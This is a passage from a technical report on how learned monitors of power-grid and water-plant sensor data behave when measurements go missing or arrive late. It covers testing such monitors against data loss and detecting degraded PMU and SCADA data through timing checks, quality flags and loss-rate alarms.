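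The paper's experiment, on a 30-bus test grid with ten PMUs, is consistent with this. When two neighbouring PMUs failed and eight phasors were lost, the errors were largest at the two buses that became unobserved and significant at some of their neighbours, while errors in most other estimates were small. *Distributed Nonlinear State Estimation in Electric Power Systems using Graph Neural Networks* (2022) reports the same local pattern after removing five measurements around two connected buses. Each paper illustrates the pattern with only one test case, so the evidence is limited. Both models remove missing measurements from the graph. According to the 2023 paper, a design with a fixed list of inputs for each bus may instead have to fill the gaps with zeros, which can make its results unreliable.

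In the 2022 paper, the estimator's error kept growing as a larger share of measurements was removed. In *Topology-Aware Graph Neural Network-based State Estimation for PMU-Unobservable Power Systems* (2025), by contrast, the average error on a 118-bus grid rose when the first of 11 PMUs failed and then almost levelled off as more failed, because the model substitutes typical values for missing measurements. The average error over a whole grid can be low even when the estimates for two or three buses are badly wrong.

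### Towards "normal" or towards alarm

The direction of the error depends on the values used to fill the gaps, on which sensors are lost together and on what the monitor is designed to detect. Holding the last value, averaging and interpolating smooth out sudden changes, so they make a classifier that detects such changes more likely to output "normal". Zeros and implausible values usually make it more likely to raise an alarm, which can cause nuisance alarms but is safer than missing a real event.

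Holding the last value can cause anomaly detectors that check whether sensors move together to raise false alarms or miss real anomalies. If one tank level is frozen while the pumps and flows around it keep changing, the usual relationship breaks and the detector raises an alarm. If every channel is frozen at the same instant, the readings stay consistent and the plant looks healthy until the outage ends, so a larger outage may trigger fewer alarms. The phase-angle example showed the same effect, since holding one value gave a false change and holding both gave none.

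The most dangerous errors occur when data loss coincides with an unusual event. *Robust Prediction when Features are Missing* (2019) shows that linear predictors built to minimise the mean squared error make large errors when the missing values are outliers. These predictors rely on the values that usually accompany the visible data, which are a poor guide to the missing readings during such an event. The same MNAR losses may also have removed fault measurements from the training data, and a model cannot learn what a fault looks like from measurements that never arrived. If events are rare, these errors will barely change the model's average accuracy.

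### Why stated confidence may not fall

A model's confidence often cannot fall in response to missing data. If last-value hold repeats a normal set of readings and no mask marks them as repeated, the model's input is identical to one from normal operation, so it produces the same answer with the same confidence.

The two-sensor example shows how overconfident a model can be when it treats a filler value as a reading. With both sensors working, the error has variance 1, and if the noises are normally distributed, the range within 1.96 of the prediction contains the true value 95% of the time. After sensor 1 is lost, the model still reports the same range, but the error now has variance 10, so the range contains the true value only about 46% of the time. Josse and colleagues point out more generally that filling each gap with a single value treats guesses and observations alike, so calculations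 based on the completed data understate the uncertainty.

Missing inputs can also undermine conformal prediction, a popular way of putting reliable ranges on a model's output. The method sets the width of the range from the model's errors on a separate set of calibration data, and its guarantee assumes that new data resemble that set. According to *Conformal Inference For Missing Data under Multiple Robust Learning* (2025), ranges that ignore missingness may be invalid. In *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, You, Ou and Shi found a case in hospital data where ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so overall, but contained it only 82% of the time for a group of patients with few missing values. Ranges can evidently fail because the gaps differ from those in the calibration data, even if there are fewer of them.

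A model can output the right uncertainty if it receives the mask and has trained on the kind of measurement loss in question. In the two-sensor example, its range would have to widen from ±1.96 to ±2.70, a small loss of precision compared with being wrong more than half the time.

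## Testing a model against data loss before relying on it

A learned monitor can give a wrong answer with full confidence when part of its input is missing, so operators need to know beforehand how it handles lost or late measurements. They can test this by replaying recorded measurements with some removed or delayed, and comparing the model's answers with those from an undisturbed run. A model may do well in one test with 10% loss and fail badly in another, depending on which measurements disappear together, when they disappear and what values other software substitutes for them.

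### Replaying a record with and without loss

Miller and colleagues described the basic procedure in 2017 for software that uses PMU data. The tester runs the software on a clean dataset and saves the results, then runs it on copies distorted in many ways and compares the new results with the saved ones. Users decide in advance how large a difference they can accept. The distortions that keep the difference within this limit form what Miller and colleagues call a performance envelope. The envelope has several dimensions because errors combine. A classifier might tolerate half-second gaps while all its PMUs are working, but only much shorter ones after one PMU has failed.

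Miller and colleagues say that a test has to cover the whole path from the PMU to the application. Deleting cells from the finished table of model inputs is the easiest way to simulate data loss, but it skips the concentrator and the programs that prepare the data. A realistic replay sends each packet with its original time stamp and arrival time through the control centre's software, which discards late values, fills gaps and rescales the result.

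In the event classifier of *Power System Event Identification based on Deep Neural Network with Information Loading* (2020), a program estimates short runs of missing readings from the rest of the data. If a PMU has sent no data for more than one second, the program treats all its readings as missing and copies those of the most closely correlated PMU. Gaps of 0.9 and 1.1 seconds can therefore give the classifier quite different data, so a test should include both.

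The replay should also not give the model better quality flags than it will get in service. *Using Synchrophasor Status Word as Data Quality Indicator* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2023) examined two years of recordings from 188 PMUs in the eastern United States. A PMU's status field still indicated good data 51% of the time when all its key measurements were missing, and 85% of the time when only some were missing. If a tester deletes values and correctly flags every deletion, a model that relies on flags will look more robust than it is.

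*Synchrophasor Measurements in the Event Signature Library* (Follum, 2022) describes a two-year PMU dataset suitable for testing, which covers all three US interconnections and includes event logs. Its publishers anonymised it to protect the companies that supplied the data, so it may be hard to tell which PMUs share a site. *An Open-Access Repository of Synchrophasor Data Quality Examples* (Biswas, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public library of labelled data faults found in two years of utility data. Testers can use these examples to insert faults that have occurred in the field.

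A model tested on field data has not necessarily been tested against data loss, because researchers often clean the data first. In *Machine Learning-Based State Estimation for an Actual Transmission System*, Moshtagh, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) tested a learned state estimator on measurements from a large US grid, where PMUs directly monitored only about 133 of 1,493 buses. They removed missing, stale and zero readings, then evaluated the model on about 300 samples from a five-minute period. This is a useful test with real instruments, but it cannot show how well the estimator works when some of them stop reporting.

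A tester can take a complete stretch of recorded data and delete values in a pattern copied from a real outage on the same network. The loss pattern is then realistic, and the tester knows the true values. However, complete stretches probably come from calm periods more often than from storms or major faults, so those events may be underrepresented. Simulated events can fill that gap, though they simplify real conditions. Replaying recorded data works only for models that monitor equipment without controlling it. A controlling model's actions change later measurements, so testing it requires a simulated plant.

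### Comparing the two runs

Four measures cover most of what an operator needs to know:

- Missed events are the share of real events for which the monitor raises no alarm.
- False alarms are best counted per day, including any that occur when the data return.
- Detection delay is the time from the start of an event to the first correct alarm.
- Calibration compares stated confidence with results. If the model gives 200 answers at 95% confidence, about ten should be wrong. If 40 are wrong, the model is overconfident.

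Accuracy over all samples is a poor substitute for these measures. If a day's recording contains one minute of faults and the monitor misses all of them because of a gap, its accuracy falls by less than 0.1 percentage points, since a day has 1,440 minutes. Calculating each measure separately for the gap and for the period just after it, when a sliding window still contains filled values, also helps.

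Average detection delay can be misleading on its own. Suppose a monitor detects five events after 1, 1, 2, 6 and 10 seconds, an average of 4. With data loss, it misses the last two and detects the others after 1, 2 and 3 seconds. The average delay falls to 2 seconds even though the monitor performs worse. Testers should report missed events alongside the delay, or count each missed event as a delay of some fixed maximum. Even when a monitor detects an event, it may estimate the start time less accurately. Biswas and colleagues found that coarser rounding of the values and intermittent data faults increased the typical error in an event's estimated start time by one to four seconds.

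Testers need to examine a model's results on complete data before they simulate loss. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, studied five anomaly detectors on datasets that included recordings from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed in Singapore. They set an alarm threshold that only 1% of the normal training data exceeded. On later SWaT data, with nothing removed, 78–80% of normal points exceeded the threshold for four detectors, and 1.3% did for the fifth. If a detector already raises an alarm most of the time, loss can hardly add false alarms, and a careless tester might conclude that the detector is robust to data loss.

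The number of events limits what a test can establish. If a monitor detects all of 30 events despite data loss, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%, since a monitor that misses 9.5% of events has a 5% chance of detecting 30 in a row. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 events without a miss. Repeating the same 30 events with hundreds of different gaps in the data shows more about the effect of the gaps, but it does not replace testing a wider range of events.

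### Equal rates with unequal effects

A PMU that sends 30 frames a second sends 1,800 a minute. If 10% go missing, those 180 frames may be scattered over the minute or form one six-second gap.

A fault that lasts half a second spans 15 frames. If 10% of frames are lost independently, an average of 1.5 of those 15 go missing, and the chance of losing them all is 0.1 to the power of 15, which is practically zero. If the same 10% is lost in one six-second gap each minute, the whole fault is hidden when the gap begins within the 5.5 seconds before it, and the chance of that is 5.5/60, or about 9%.

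Scattered loss also does more damage by leaving fewer windows complete. If each frame independently has a 10% chance of being lost and a classifier uses windows of 30 frames, the chance that a window is complete is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%.

| | 180 scattered frames | One gap of 180 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Windows with something missing | about 96% | about 12% |
| Windows with nothing left | practically none | about 8% |
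| Half-second faults hidden completely | practically none | about 9% |

A classifier that rejects incomplete windows would almost never work under scattered loss, but would keep working most of the time under burst loss. One that fills short gaps well would do better under scattered loss. Reporting only "accuracy at 10% loss" hides this difference.

Miller and colleagues give an example of a limit on both the loss rate and the length of gaps. Their hypothetical application uses the latest ten samples and requires that fewer than half be missing, with no more than three missing in a row. A data stream that lost only four of the ten samples would meet the limit on the loss rate, but it would violate the limit on gap length if those four were consecutive.

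### What field records say about realistic levels

Most interruptions are very short. *Data quality issues for synchrophasor applications Part I* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports four weeks of statistics from grid sensors that plug into ordinary wall outlets and send ten frames a second over the public internet. About 95% of the loss events involved one to three consecutive packets, or at most 0.3 seconds. Utility PMUs use different networks, so the exact figure may not apply to them.

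Even when 95% of loss events are short, most of the missing data can be in the few long ones. Suppose 95 of 100 events lose two packets each and the other five last a minute and lose 600 packets each. The short events lose 190 packets in total and the long ones 3,000, so five events account for 94% of the missing data. A test that reproduces only the short events would then leave out most of the loss.

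Records over longer periods show much more missing data. Cheng and colleagues found that most of their 188 PMUs were missing 5–20% of the key measurements over two years, and that a few had no data for particular measurements. They attribute missing data mainly to the way companies set up their systems, which suggests that some of it would be easy to fix. *A Graph Neural Network with Auxiliary Task Learning* (2025) reports that about 10–30% of PMU measurements in the daily operations of China Southern Power Grid are missing or anomalous. That figure includes wrong values, so the share of missing ones must be lower.

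An archive does not reliably show what data a live model received. Miller and colleagues distinguish a drop-out, where data do not arrive in time, from a gap, where the data do not exist. Another database may later supply values that dropped out, so an archive can be more complete than the live stream was. Storage errors can also remove values that did arrive. The best record is a log kept at the model's input, which a utility can start months before it puts the model into service.

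To simulate bursts of lost samples, Miller and colleagues suggest a two-state model. In its simplest form, the link is either working or down. A working link fails before the next sample with probability p, and a failed link recovers with probability q. The average gap lasts 1/q samples, and the share of lost samples is p/(p + q). For 10% loss in gaps that average six seconds at 30 frames a second, q is 1/180 and p is 1/1,620.

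A single model of this kind cannot produce both the common short gaps and the rare long ones. If q is set to about 0.63, 95% of gaps last no more than three samples, which matches the figure from Huang and colleagues, but only about one gap in 22,000 lasts longer than ten samples. Firewalls and cables have failed for minutes or hours, so a tester has to add long outages separately.

A test also needs realistic delays. Huang and colleagues found that high delays often accompanied lost packets, and that delay could change dramatically within a minute. Adding the same 50 milliseconds to every packet would reproduce neither effect. A better test replays recorded arrival times, then lengthens the delays so that progressively more packets miss the concentrator's deadline.

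How much delay and loss is acceptable depends on the job. *Experimental End-To-End Delay Analysis of LTE cat-M With High-Rate Synchrophasor Communications* (2022) puts the limit at a few milliseconds for protection and control, and at around a second for state estimation. Miller and colleagues list requirements for 21 applications, including these:

| Application | Delivery time | Loss tolerated |
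|---|---|---|
| Protection against generators falling out of step | 10 milliseconds | None |
| Event detection for automatic emergency schemes | 20 milliseconds | 1 report |
| Anomaly detection and alarms | 100 milliseconds | 120 reports (2 seconds at 60 a second) |
| State estimation | 1 second | 1 second |
| Monitoring of slow power swings | 50 milliseconds | 10 seconds |

These numbers are what users and developers expected of the software, so they are useful as test targets but are not evidence that any given model meets them. The figure for anomaly detection looks generous for a learned classifier, since an entire fault could start and end within a two-second gap.

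### Patterns worth testing

The field evidence suggests a starting set like the one below. The levels are only examples, and a utility with its own records should base the levels on those records.

| Pattern | Example of a test level | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered samples | Gaps of one to three samples, at total rates of 1%, 5% and 20% | Poor filling of small holes |
| Bursts | Gaps of 1 second, 6 seconds and 5 minutes | Hidden events and slow recovery |
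| Whole devices | Each device in turn, then each pair | Reliance on one instrument |
| Whole sites | Each site or local concentrator, for minutes to hours | Shared links and missing backups |
| Loss during an event | Gaps that begin before, at and after the start of the event | Failures when the monitor matters most |
| Worst-case loss | The most harmful loss within a fixed limit | How bad the result could get |

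Data loss during an event needs its own test because randomly placed gaps will hardly ever overlap an event. If a recording has one half-second fault and one six-second gap an hour, they overlap about once in 550 hours. In real networks, however, the same short circuit or storm may cause both. Testers should therefore place gaps deliberately and move them across the event in small steps. A gap at the start of the event may delay the alarm, and one in the middle may make a single fault look like two.

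Testers can often try every combination of whole-device failures. A grid with 11 PMUs, for example, has 11 single failures and 55 pairs. The tester should report both the average and the worst result, because the average can look acceptable even if losing one pair leaves part of the grid unmonitored.

A worst-case test searches for the data loss that most harms the model within a set limit, such as the loss of one device or three inputs. It does not estimate how often such a loss will occur.

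### A worst-case test from 2020

Ozdagli, Barreto and Koutsoukos (2020), in *@PAD*, ran an early test of this kind on a classifier of power-grid events. Their data came from a small transmission network with four PMUs. Each PMU supplied 29 inputs and control-panel logs supplied another 12, for a total of 128. The classifier had to distinguish attacks, such as forged commands and changed relay settings, from "normal" events, which included short circuits and maintenance. It was a very small neural network, with one hidden layer of five neurons.

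The test data contained 774 attack events and 220 normal ones. For each attack event, the researchers looked for a single input that, if set to zero, would make the classifier classify the attack as normal. They left the normal events unchanged. They then trained a new network on a mixture of 25% original data and 75% data with such deletions, and repeated the worst-case test on it.

| | Original model, complete data | Original model, worst single input zeroed | Retrained model, worst single input zeroed |
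|---|---|---|---|
| Attack events detected (of 774) | 708 | 202 | 266 |
| Normal events recognised (of 220) | 107 | 107 | 124 |
| Accuracy | 83% | 31% | 39% |

The share of attacks detected fell from 91% to 26%, and retraining raised it only to 34%. (The counts in the first column give an accuracy of 82%, slightly less than the 83% the paper reports.) With three inputs zeroed, the original model's accuracy was 16% and a retrained model's was 26%. With six zeroed, the figures were 13% and 20%. The 107 correctly recognised normal events alone make up 11% of the test data, so at 13% accuracy the original model detected only about 20 of the 774 attacks.

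The classifier was not very good even before any data were deleted. It wrongly called 113 of the 220 normal events attacks, and its accuracy was 83%, compared with 78% for a program that always answered "attack". This does not explain the fall in accuracy, because the worst-case deletions changed the answer for 506 attacks that the model had detected.

Testers need to search for new worst-case deletions each time a model is retrained, because a fixed set of hard cases becomes too easy once the model has trained on similar ones. When Ozdagli and colleagues retrained a model, it scored about 80% on the deletions chosen to fool the old version, an almost complete recovery on those cases, but 39% on deletions chosen to fool the new version. They tried only one round of retraining and suggest that repeated rounds might work better.

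Several assumptions make the test harsher than most real outages:

- The attacker knows the model completely and can see the measurements.
- A missing value always becomes zero. Another filler might do less harm, or more.
- The test treats every record separately, without any connection in time. An actual outage would usually affect a series of records in the same way, whereas here the missing input could change from one event to the next.
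- One input is not one device. A failed PMU would remove 29 inputs together, and the test does not show whether this would be better or worse.

The paper also gives no result for inputs lost at random, which makes it hard to judge the risk from ordinary faults. If each of the 506 events could be hidden by the loss of only one particular input out of the 128, losing a random input would hide about four events on average (506 divided by 128). If the loss of any one of many inputs could hide each event, the number would be far higher. The published figures are consistent with either case, so a utility that repeats the test should include random deletions as well as worst-case ones.

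### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on grid event classification shows that a model can identify most faults with only a few working sensors. Phung, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Understanding the limits of snapshot-based fault diagnosis in distribution networks*, trained classifiers to distinguish three types of short circuit using voltages measured at a single instant. They simulated about 9,000 faults on each of three standard test networks, with 13, 34 and 123 nodes. With three PMUs that just met the usual accuracy standard, the classifiers identified 90–96% of faults correctly. With more precise PMUs made for local distribution networks, they identified 96–99%.

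These figures are for three working sensors. The researchers' method for choosing sensor locations includes an option to require that fault types remain distinguishable after the loss of any one sensor. Even with this condition, a utility would still have to remove each sensor in turn to measure how far accuracy falls.

*Topology-Aware Graph Neural Network-based State Estimation for PMU-Unobservable Power Systems* measured the effect of losing whole PMUs. Errors almost stopped growing after the first PMU failure, but this result is an average over all combinations of failed PMUs. The figure for two failures, for example, averages 55 cases. The study found a similar pattern on a grid with 2,000 buses, also on average. Either result could hide a few combinations with much larger errors.

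Phung and colleagues also point out that many studies misapply the accuracy standard when they simulate measurement noise. The standard limits the total error of a phasor to 1%, but these studies use 1% as the standard deviation, which simulates a device that exceeds the limit in 56% of its measurements. Loss tests can be misapplied in a similar way if researchers don't specify whether "10%" refers to samples, channels or devices.

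The recent evidence on security assessment concerns noise rather than data loss. *An Accurate and Fast Start-up Scheme for Power System Real-time Emergency Control* (2026) added random noise to simulated PMU data to test an index that warns of instability. The index still gave the right answer at noise levels that caused two other indexes to give wrong ones. Noise changes every value slightly but removes none, so the test does not show how the index would perform if a PMU stopped sending data. The noise test is also somewhat idealised. Miller and colleagues cite work by two US government laboratories which found that the errors of real PMUs are systematic and do not follow a simple bell curve.

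An older study suggests why security models need their own tests for data loss. *Application of Machine Learning for Online Dynamic Security Assessment* (Nath, Sen Biswas and Pal, 2019) compared four types of model on a simulated 118-bus grid, with 4,800 cases for each season. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was the most accurate on clean data. When the researchers added realistic measurement errors, a support vector machine did best and the random forest lost much of its advantage. Missing data could well change the ranking too, and a model chosen for its accuracy on clean data would then be the wrong choice.

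SWaT and WADI, a related water-distribution testbed, record one reading a second. Researchers commonly reduce this to one every ten seconds, and *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026) cites earlier work in which reductions in this range left detection largely unchanged. Discarding nine readings in ten therefore seems to do little harm in a process where tank levels change slowly.

But this is a mild kind of loss. The remaining readings are evenly spaced, and the study reduces the training and test data in the same way, so the model is never tested on a pattern it wasn't trained on. One common version takes the median of every ten readings, so it still uses all of them. An outage of nine hours in every ten would have the same loss rate but a very different effect.

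These benchmarks also contain real gaps, which researchers normally remove when preparing the data. Four of WADI's channels are entirely empty, and some others have short gaps. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) drops the empty channels and fills the short gaps from neighbouring rows. This is reasonable for a study of attacks on the plant, but the resulting scores measure how the detector performs with complete data.

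The most direct recent test in the water sector concerns forecasting. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) describes a model that predicts how a wastewater plant will respond to different control plans. The researchers took 64 complete stretches of data and hid the most recent readings of some sensors:

| Readings hidden | Increase in typical error |
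|---|---|
| Ammonium, last 60 time steps | 2.2% for ammonium, 1.6% for nitrate |
| Ammonium and oxygen, last 180 steps | 5.1% for ammonium, 1.7% for nitrous oxide |
| Ammonium, nitrate, nitrous oxide and oxygen, last 360 steps | 6.3% for ammonium, 9.6% for nitrate, 3.6% for nitrous oxide, 2.8% for oxygen |

The errors grew slowly even when readings from four sensors were missing for a long time. The researchers conclude that short outages need not rule out using the model, but that long ones affecting several sensors should reduce confidence in it. The test was fairly demanding because it hid the latest readings, which are usually the most informative. But the 64 stretches were chosen at random, so few may have included a sudden change in the plant. The test also measured forecast errors, and an anomaly detector with a sharp alarm threshold might react quite differently to the same gaps.

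Some work on missing grid data considers only very short gaps. El Mrabet and Ranganathan describe a method for recovering lost PMU data that was designed on the assumption that at most three packets in a row would be lost. They also report that one popular family of recovery methods works well when samples are lost at random but poorly when consecutive samples are missing. A utility that reads that a method works with "30% missing data" should check whether the losses were random or consecutive before expecting the same result in an outage.

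Even the recent studies that removed whole PMUs or long blocks of data created the losses artificially. A stronger test would replay the record of an actual outage, including its arrival times and filler values, through a model that is about to enter service.

### How realistic selective loss is

Ordinary faults remove inputs regardless of which loss would be most harmful for each event. A single channel can fail, as in the PMUs that have no data for one measurement, but it then stays missing whatever happens on the grid. Most other faults remove a device, a link or a site, and for these the device and site tests are a better guide than the 31% figure from Ozdagli and colleagues.

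A deliberate attacker could be more selective, though the attacker in the 2020 test would have to know the model, see the measurements and act on each event separately and quickly enough. Less precise selection is more plausible. gHale (2026), in *Cyber Threat Without Hacking into a System*, reports that University of British Columbia researchers disrupted laboratory models of a water-treatment plant by interrupting only a small part of its communications. The demonstration concerned the plant's operation, so it does not show how much accuracy a learned monitor would lose.

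It seems sensible to put a model into service only if it still performs acceptably when data from the worst device or the worst site is lost, and to use the loss of the worst single input mainly to compare candidate models. If one missing input can reverse hundreds of answers, the model depends on it too heavily, whether or not an attacker could exploit this. Utilities should protect the detailed results like other security information, because a list of the most harmful losses would be as useful to attackers as to engineers.

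## Detecting degraded measurements and telling an attack from a fault

Tests can establish how much data loss a monitor can tolerate, but utilities still need to detect when losses reach that level in service. The model's own confidence is a poor guide, so utilities need separate checks on the incoming data. The simplest checks use only arrival times, while the most complex need a model of the physical system. All of them work best early in the data chain, before a concentrator or database has filled in missing values.

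### Silence, order and age

A heartbeat check is a timer that restarts with every message and raises an alarm when it runs out. For a PMU that sends 30 frames a second, a limit of 0.2 seconds tolerates five missing frames in a row. Many SCADA devices are harder to time because they send a value only when it changes, so silence may just mean that the value has not changed. IEC 60870-5-104 (IEC 104), a protocol that connects substations with control centres, deals with this through test frames, which either end can send after a quiet period and the other end has to confirm (Matoušek, 2017, *Description and analysis of IEC 104 Protocol*).

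A confirmed test frame proves that the link works, but the sensor may still have failed. A heartbeat on a concentrator's output detects even less, because the concentrator keeps sending 30 combined frames a second after one of its PMUs has failed.

Sequence numbers reveal single lost messages, duplicates and reordering. Each IEC 104 data message carries a 15-bit number that rises by one with each message, so a check has to accept 0 after 32,767. The numbers also return to zero with each new connection, so an unexpected zero is a useful sign of a restart or a broken link. IEC 104 runs over TCP, which resends lost packets, so a poor link usually causes delays and broken connections but few missing numbers. The sender buffers unacknowledged messages, and some may arrive long after their measurements were taken.

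PMU frames have no sequence number, but their time stamps come at fixed intervals, so a program can use those to find missing frames. It needs to tolerate small differences from the expected times, because Cheng and colleagues found three styles of rounding among their 188 PMUs. The same frame could carry the time 0.13334, 0.133 or 0.132 seconds. They also found an hour in which the records of 79 PMUs had been stored twice. Such duplicates can hide losses from a program that only counts frames, so it should count distinct time stamps.

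The age check subtracts a measurement's time stamp from the receiver's clock. It detects late data and old values that keep arriving in order. It fails if the SCADA server stamps values on arrival, because the stamp then leaves out any earlier delay, or if upstream software repeats an old value with a new stamp. It also cannot detect small clock errors. At 60 Hz, a one-millisecond clock error shifts a phase angle by 21.6 degrees, but a sensible age limit for PMU data is tens or hundreds of milliseconds.

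### What the quality flags mean

The PMU standard, IEEE C37.118, gives each PMU's block of data a 16-bit status word. In the 2011 version, the top two bits are 00 for good data and 01 for a PMU error with no information about the data. Both 10 and 11 mean the values should not be used, and 10 covers test mode and filler values inserted for missing data. Other bits show whether the clock is synchronised, how long it has been without its reference, and whether later processing changed the data.

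IEC 104 and DNP3, another common SCADA protocol, attach flags to individual values. The bit definitions in the table come from WinCC OA's *Quality identification*, Schneider Electric's *DNP3 Driver-Specific &lt;Update Type&gt; Status Values* and the 2011 PMU standard.

| Condition | IEEE C37.118 (per PMU) | IEC 104 (per value) | DNP3 (per value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusable or suspect | Top bits 10 or 11 | Invalid | "Online" flag absent |
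| Old value | No flag; use the time stamp | Not topical | "Online" absent, or "comms lost" |
| Substituted value | Top bits 10, or "data modified" | Substituted | Local or remote forced |
| Outside the range | No flag | Overflow | Over-range |

According to Schneider Electric, DNP3's "comms lost" flag applies only to devices behind the outstation (the remote unit that reports to the control centre), and the value sent with it is the last one the outstation had. If the link between the outstation and the control centre fails, no flag can arrive, so the control centre's SCADA software has to mark the values itself. DNP3 also has a "restarting" flag for a device that has not yet read its inputs. The value sent with it may be the last one before the restart, a default such as zero, or a random number.

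Translation between programs can make these flags less useful. OPC, a standard for passing data between industrial programs, gives every value a quality number, and 192 or more means good. Elipse's *Quality Information* describes SCADA software that gives a forced DNP3 value the number 216, "good, local override". The software treats substituted IEC 104 values similarly, but marks "not topical" values as "bad". A filter that keeps everything marked good will therefore pass substituted values to the model. The program that prepares the model's input should read the detailed code and treat overrides as missing, unless the model was trained on them.

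### How reliable the flags are in the field

The two-year study by Cheng and colleagues is the best evidence on PMU flags. The status word often indicated no problem when data were missing. It was also zero, meaning good data and no other condition to report, for 99.76% of unreasonable values, such as a voltage more than twice the nominal level. Only 2% of all status words in the dataset were nonzero, and most of those concerned clock synchronisation.

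Even the clock flags were inconsistent. Hu and Cheng (2023) found in *Synchrophasor System Data Quality* that the "not synchronised" bit was missing in about 36% of cases where a PMU's clock had been without its reference for more than ten seconds. Part of the problem is that the 2005 and 2011 versions of the standard define some bits differently, and the records did not show which version each PMU followed. Concentrators can also rewrite the bits in transit. The study therefore cannot establish how often the PMUs themselves were at fault, but a model that receives the data gets the bad flags whatever their cause.

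A larger analysis, using 27 terabytes of data from the Eastern, Western and Texas grids, reached the same conclusion. Brancaccio (2026) reports in *D&amp;NMTT Report out* that a large percentage of bad frames still had normal-looking status bits, and recommends adding other validation routines rather than relying on the status word alone.

Brazil's national grid operator, ONS, came to a similar view from daily operation. The CIGRE paper *A Multi-Criteria Method for Continuous PMU Data Quality Evaluation* (Lira, Los and Volskis, 2026) found that filtering by quality bits alone would let some outliers through. Its method combines several criteria in real time and passes only data from high-quality PMUs to analysis programs, wall displays and alarms. The paper reports that this deals with nearly all the known problems in the Brazilian grid. *Brazil's Open-Source Wide Area Grid Monitoring Capability*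 (Lira, 2026) describes the wider system, which has more than 1,000 PMUs. One program scores and classifies each measurement, and another selects the best available one for the operators' displays.

A flag that indicates a problem is still worth acting on, because the field evidence shows only that the absence of a flag is little assurance that there is no problem.

### Values that stop moving

A frozen-value test looks for a reading that repeats exactly for too long. It can catch last-value hold even when time stamps and flags look normal. Grid frequency suits the test because it never stays exactly constant. Of the 188 PMUs in the field study, four reported exactly 60 Hz all the time and another 14 did so periodically, probably because of configuration errors.

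The number of identical readings in a row that suggests a frozen channel depends on the channel. Suppose noise and rounding give a healthy reading a 20% chance of matching the previous one, independently each time. At 30 frames a second, ten matches in a row would occur by chance about every five days, but 15 in a row only about once in 40 years. A limit of 15 matches would detect a frozen channel in half a second. Real readings are not independent, so the limit should be set from healthy recordings of the same channel.

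The test is much weaker in a water plant because a closed valve or an idle pump can give the same reading for days, and a tank level may not change for an hour. The test also misses interpolated values, which keep changing along a straight line.

### Setting an alarm on the loss rate

Some loss is normal, so a loss-rate alarm needs a threshold. For example, if a PMU sends 30 frames a second and each frame normally has an independent 1% chance of being lost, a ten-second window will be missing three of its 300 frames on average.

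The number of missing frames in a 300-frame window follows a binomial distribution. The chance of k missing frames is C(300, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(300−k), where C(300, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 300. The chance of 10 or more missing frames is 0.00102. There are 8,640 such windows in a day, so an alarm set at 10 missing frames will produce about 8.8 false alarms a day. The chance of 15 or more is 0.00000053, so an alarm set at 15 will produce one false alarm in about seven months.

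Either threshold might be tolerable for one stream. With 1,000 streams, the lower one gives almost 9,000 false alarms a day and the higher one about five. However, the higher threshold takes longer to detect a rise in losses. If the loss rate triples to 3%, about 4% of windows reach 15 missing frames, so the first alarm takes around four minutes on average, compared with less than half a minute for a threshold of 10.

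The calculation above assumes that losses are independent, so it doesn't hold when they come in bursts. In the next table, the loss rate stays at 1% and only the pattern of losses changes.

| How 1% of a day's frames are lost | Windows with 10 or more missing | Windows with 15 or more missing |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | about 9 | 0.005 |
| In half-second bursts at random times | about 1,550 | about 1,500 |
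| In one outage of 14.4 minutes | about 87 | about 87 |

A half-second burst removes 15 frames, so nearly every burst reaches both the threshold of 10 and the threshold of 15. Raising the threshold from 10 to 15 cuts false alarms almost 2,000-fold when losses are independent but hardly changes them when losses come in bursts. A utility should log the counts of lost frames for each stream over some months and set the threshold at a level the stream seldom reaches in normal operation.

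The higher threshold can also miss a gap of almost a second, because a burst of 28 lost frames split evenly between two windows leaves each window only 14 short. A separate alarm on the longest gap solves this. Under independent 1% loss, four frames in a row would go missing about once in 39 days, so an alarm at four is quick and rarely false. On a link with frequent short bursts, this alarm would also need a higher limit.

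Detecting slow deterioration requires counting losses over a longer period. Hu and Cheng warn that losses below the alarm threshold get little attention, although some grow into major ones. A stream of 30 frames per second that loses 1% of its frames loses 25,920 a day, with a standard deviation of only 160 if the losses are independent. A rise to 1.1% adds 2,592 lost frames a day, which is obvious in the daily total but practically undetectable in ten-second windows.

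Counting by site makes the alarm more specific. Suppose a site has ten such streams. If their losses were independent, at least three of them would reach 10 missing frames in the same window only about once in two and a half years. When this happens, the streams almost certainly share a cause, such as a link or a concentrator. A site alarm can therefore use a lower threshold per stream than an alarm on a single stream.

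### Comparing values with physics and other sensors

The most demanding checks test whether the values are consistent with each other. A water utility can compare the change in a tank's level with the flows in and out. A grid operator can use the state estimator's residuals, which are the differences between the measurements and the values calculated from the estimated state. If software keeps repeating the last value of one phase angle while the neighbouring angles advance, the residuals should grow.

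*Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) tested such a check on a simulated 14-bus grid. A detector that used only the residuals caught 99% of crudely altered measurements, with false alarms in about 6% of normal cases. It caught 7% of falsified values that obeyed the grid equations, hardly more than its false-alarm rate. It did no better with attacks that disturbed the network traffic but left the measurements consistent. A detector that used traffic features caught all of these traffic attacks.

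Physical checks cannot replace the age check, because stale data can also satisfy the equations. If every value from a region is ten seconds old, the values correctly describe the grid as it was ten seconds ago, so their residuals are small.

An outage also weakens these checks when operators need them most, because the checks rely on redundancy and each lost measurement leaves less to compare. The researchers' 14-bus estimator had 72 measurements for 27 unknowns. If only 27 measurements were left, just enough to determine the state, the estimate would fit them perfectly however wrong they were.

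Where no good physical equation exists, a learned forecast can take its place. Rodionov, Butin and colleagues (2026), in *Synchrophasor data reliability monitoring in power system operational mode analysis*, tested this on recordings from the Russian grid and concluded that fairly simple neural networks can find hidden artefacts in PMU data. However, Fang, Blum and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* that a detector trained only on normal data accepts a false series of readings if the series could have occurred in normal operation. A recording of yesterday's readings would pass for the same reason.

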